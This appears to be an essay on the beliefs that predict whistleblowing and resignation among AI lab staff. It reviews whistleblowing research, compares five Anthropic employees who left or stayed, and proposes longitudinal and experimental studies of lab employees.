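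The researchers then tried to change the preference by having 142 people write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale of willingness to report, the fairness group averaged 4.98 and the loyalty group 4.47, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. The gap was somewhat smaller in a repeat with 151 people. In another experiment, 157 people wrote similar essays and then saw sloppy work that another online worker had supposedly done. The fairness group was more willing to report the worker, but reporting carried no risk.

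Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, studied people who had more to lose, using a 2010 survey of US federal employees. Of those invited, 42,020 (58%) responded, and about 3,800 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. The researchers compared 1,764 who had told someone able to act, such as a supervisor or an inspector general, with 1,312 who had not reported it.

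Of the 14 attitudes and circumstances in the analysis, concern for others had the strongest link with reporting. This concern included wanting to make a difference in society and being willing to stand up for other people's rights despite ridicule. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of having reported by 1.32. Each extra point of loyalty, which meant worrying about harm to co-workers or to the agency's reputation, multiplied them by 0.88. Since 57% of the employees in the comparison had reported, an extra point of concern would raise a typical employee's chance of reporting to about 64%, while an extra point of loyalty would lower it to about 54%. Both effects are modest, and the loyalty effect became borderline once the researchers accounted for how frequent and expensive the wrongdoing was.

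Fear of reprisal predicted what the federal employees said they would do in a hypothetical case, but not whether they had reported a real one. But those who said protection and anonymity were important to them were less likely to have reported, so fear may still have affected reporting.

Most whistleblowers in the survey had reported only inside their agency. Of the 359 who went outside it, 272 had also reported inside. Employees who thought their agency was fair, or who said it had taught them how to report wrongdoing, were more likely to report only internally. Moral concerns made no clear difference to this choice. A lab that wants to hear about problems before journalists do therefore has a practical reason to treat its staff fairly and explain its reporting procedures.

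The survey has the usual problem that it measured attitudes after the decision, and someone who has reported their boss may start to think of themselves as a defender of the public. To avoid this, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 American workers about the same attitudes before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty again predicted willingness to report, and nothing else did, though this time the decision was hypothetical. When the workers guessed what would matter most, they ranked fear and protection from reprisal near the top, concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh. If lab employees make the same mistake, they may attribute a colleague's silence to fear when the colleague is mainly worried about hurting the team.

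Federal employees and AI lab employees have different things to report. About 60% of the wrongdoing in the survey was waste, and only 4% was a danger to public health or safety. Federal employees were less likely to report a problem if they doubted that they had enough proof or that it was serious enough. Such doubts are probably common at AI labs, where the harm that staff fear most hasn't happened yet.

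Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that the choice may also be between two loyalties. A researcher who reports a bad decision may be disloyal to the team but loyal to the company's mission, or to humanity. They suggest that reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to could make whistleblowing easier. Labs that say they exist to benefit humanity already give their staff such a reminder. But this could make whistleblowing harder if employees come to think that whatever helps the company helps humanity.

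Willingness to report also depends on who has done wrong. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants, all measuring intentions to report. People were less willing to report someone they felt close to, by 0.46 of a standard deviation, but more willing to report someone near their own rank, by 0.34. The 2005 meta-analysis had found that closeness made people more willing to report, perhaps because it did not separate friendship from rank. At a lab, the person behind a risky launch is often a senior executive and sometimes a friend, and these experiments suggest that people are less willing to report either.

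### Thinking it is one's own job

Beliefs about responsibility may matter more than general moral values. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of people's intentions to report wrongdoing. In 18 of the 19 studies that examined personal responsibility, people who felt more personally responsible were more willing to report. In the other, this was true only when they could report anonymously. In all five studies of role responsibility, people were more willing to report when doing so was part of their job.

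Counting studies in this way shows the direction of an effect but not its size, and journals tend to prefer positive results. But *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, an earlier review by Vadera, Aguilera and Caza that included real reporting, also found consistent results for people who saw whistleblowing as part of their role. The results for personal morality were mixed. This needn't contradict the federal survey, because concern for the public is only one part of morality.

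If these findings apply to the labs, an engineer who thinks it is up to executives or Congress to prevent an AI catastrophe is less likely to report a danger than an equally worried colleague who feels responsible for preventing one. Jerry Burger's findings about responsibility in Milgram's experiment suggest the same. But the decision could also lead to the belief, because someone who has chosen to keep quiet has a motive to think that reporting is somebody else's job.

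Colleagues' beliefs seem to matter too. The Psychologist describes a survey by the whistleblowing researcher Marcia Miceli and her team, in which people were less likely to report if they said their co-workers thought "someone else would report it". This resembles the result of Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, but in real workplaces. People were also more likely to act on problems in their own field, as when a finance expert notices something odd in a budget. So an evaluator at a lab may report a bad test result more readily than a pretraining engineer who is just as alarmed by it.

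Employees also keep quiet when they think reporting would be futile, as Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) note. One study in Nicholls and colleagues' review found that people who felt hopeless were less willing to report wrongdoing. The fatalism that Jacob Coxon noticed among his colleagues could therefore discourage them from speaking out as well as from leaving. This is only an inference, since an engineer can think nobody will stop the global race and still expect a manager to fix a broken safeguard.

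### Two older studies of technology workers

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns at work, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because their position was insecure or the organisation's incentives worked against them. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need collective power to fix ethical problems, as well as help noticing them.

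*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to other military work such as logistics. They placed a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in national militaries.

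Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers answered in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the engineers worked in many kinds of organisation, including non-profits. Neither study tracked whether people's beliefs predicted who later reported a problem or resigned.

### Why leaving is a different decision

The same belief can make someone more likely to report a problem and less likely to leave. In Nicholls and colleagues' review, 16 studies found that people who trusted their organisation and its managers were more willing to report wrongdoing, and ten found the same for people who felt committed to the organisation. Trust plausibly matters because there is little point in telling managers about a problem if they won't act on it. But low commitment is also among the best predictors of leaving, along with dissatisfaction, job hunting and an intention to quit, according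 to *A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000). Most of the resignations in that study probably had nothing to do with conscience.

Albert Hirschman's account of loyalty predicts that an employee who trusts the chief executive may raise an alarm inside the lab several times before considering leaving. If nothing changes, the employee may lose that trust and leave. William Saunders followed roughly this path at OpenAI.

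Seniority may also favour speaking out over leaving. The chapter *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's suggestion that older, higher-ranking employees with long service are more likely to have the commitment and power to speak out. So even if Samuel Marks is right that senior lab staff are the most worried, they may not be the most likely to resign, although they can best afford to.

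Very little research directly connects whistleblowing with leaving. One study in the 2021 review found no link between people's intention to stay or leave and their willingness to blow the whistle. The federal survey is of little use for studying exit because it covered only current employees, which excluded anyone who had reported a problem and then quit or lost their job.

Some people, like Geoffrey Hinton at Google, leave so that they can speak. Others, like Coxon, speak only about why they left, so research on whistleblowers may not explain their decisions well.

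### Five people from Anthropic

Coxon, Joe Benton and Shaya Zarkesh all left Anthropic in late summer 2026 and later explained why in public. Evan Hubinger and Marks stayed, and explained their beliefs more briefly. The table compares their views, with "unclear" where their public remarks don't give a clear answer.

| | Size of the danger | Anthropic's effect | Own influence inside | Prospect of slowing the race | Use outside the labs |
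|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon (left) | Greater than from any other human activity | Earnest, but not acting responsibly | Unclear | Wants governments or the whole industry to act | Unclear |
| Benton (left) | Humanity may not survive | Unclear, since he blames competition | Unclear | Technically possible, but lacks political will | Can help to show that independent checks work |
| Zarkesh (left) | Unclear | No longer confident that it is good for the world | Feared his work was doing harm | Depends on trust between labs | Unclear |
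| Hubinger (stayed) | Over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Trying its best | Unclear | Signed the July letter | Unclear |
| Marks (stayed) | Extinction possible within a few years | Unclear | Hopes his research will reduce the danger | Looks to collective action | Unclear |

Belief in the danger doesn't distinguish those who left from those who stayed. In the reply Axios quotes, Hubinger repeated Coxon's words "earnestly believe". Benton says Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on these problems for almost a decade and means what he says about the risk.

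Their hopes for regulation don't separate them either. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all signed the July letter. Benton is optimistic that people can build technical tools to control the pace of AI, and thinks even holding progress at today's speed could be a win. But he doubts that the political will exists.

They differ more over the company, since Hubinger gives Anthropic more credit than Coxon or Zarkesh does. But Benton left without singling Anthropic out for blame, and Joe Carlsmith joined despite his pessimistic view of what the company might do.

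The most important belief may be what each person thinks they can achieve where they work. Marks is hopeful about his own work at Anthropic, Zarkesh lost that hope, and Benton expects to help from METR. This belief may depend largely on their jobs. Both of the people who stayed work on alignment, while Coxon trained models and Zarkesh ran a research infrastructure team. Safety researchers can more easily believe that their daily work reduces the danger, and they may be right.

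With only five people, a belief could easily separate the groups by luck. If a coin toss decided whether each person held each of five beliefs, any one belief would have a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly dividing the three who left from the two who stayed. The chance that at least one of the five beliefs would do so is about 28%. All five people also described their beliefs after making their decisions, so they had a reason to emphasise the beliefs that supported what they did.

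### The employees nobody hears from

Even if most people who leave a lab share a belief, most people who hold it may stay. As an invented example, suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 5% of them leave in a year. If 80% of those who leave and 60% of those who stay think that AI could cause human extinction, then 610 employees hold that belief, and only 40 of them (about 7%) leave.

| | Leave | Stay | Share who leave |
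|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI could cause extinction | 40 | 570 | 6.6% |
| Don't think so | 10 | 380 | 2.6% |

Employees who hold this belief are about two and a half times as likely to leave as those who don't, but more than 93% of those who hold it stay. Someone who talked only to people who had left would miss this majority and might conclude that the belief usually drives employees out.

The figures become more misleading if only some of these people speak publicly. If 20 of the 40 worried leavers announce their reasons but only one of the ten others does, about 95% of the leavers who speak publicly are worried about extinction. The same thing could happen among those who stay, since an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to reply to a frightened colleague's resignation. If 20 worried stayers and one other speak publicly, about 95% of that group is worried too.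 Someone comparing the two public groups would conclude that worry is unrelated to leaving, although worried employees in this example are much more likely to leave.

This may be why Coxon and Hubinger sound so similar. Both are known for what they said about extinction, so comparing them can't show whether fear of extinction makes people leave. That fear probably has some effect, because someone who thinks the danger is negligible has no reason to resign over it.

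Complete figures for the whole lab still wouldn't show that the belief causes people to leave. If senior staff are both more worried and richer than their junior colleagues, they might leave more often because they can afford to.

### How to study lab staff

No published study appears to have measured how any of these beliefs relate to whistleblowing or exit at a frontier lab. The best data on actual reporting come from federal employees and cover their loyalty, doubts and concern for others. Most of the evidence on personal responsibility comes from hypothetical cases. Worried employees may stay in their jobs because they trust their lab's leaders or are fatalistic about the AI race, but this is inferred from testimony and from research on other workplaces.

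To find out which beliefs go with whistleblowing and resignation, an independent group could ask lab employees about their beliefs and then follow them for two or three years, whether or not they stayed. It would record separately who raised a concern inside the company, who took one outside and who resigned. It would also need to record where people went, because someone who moves to a rival lab has made a different judgement from someone who joins METR. Information about each person's job, seniority, visa and unvested shares would help separate the effect of a belief from the effect of what the person could lose by acting on it.

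The study would probably have to cover several labs to include enough leavers. If all 1,000 employees in the invented example took part, the gap between 80% of leavers and 60% of stayers would be more than three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it would be hard to dismiss as luck. If only 300 took part, about 15 of them would leave, and the gap would be less than twice its standard error.

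Following people in this way would show which beliefs come before a decision, but an experiment would better show what causes it. A lab could tell a random half of its teams that reporting safety concerns is part of everyone's job, then count the well-founded reports from each half. If the teams that were told this made more, that would be good evidence that a sense of responsibility leads people to speak up.

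Vesting dates could help explain exit, since they change how much money employees lose by leaving but don't directly change their views of AI. If worried employees resigned mostly in the weeks after a large block of shares vested, many of them had probably decided much earlier to leave and were waiting for the money.
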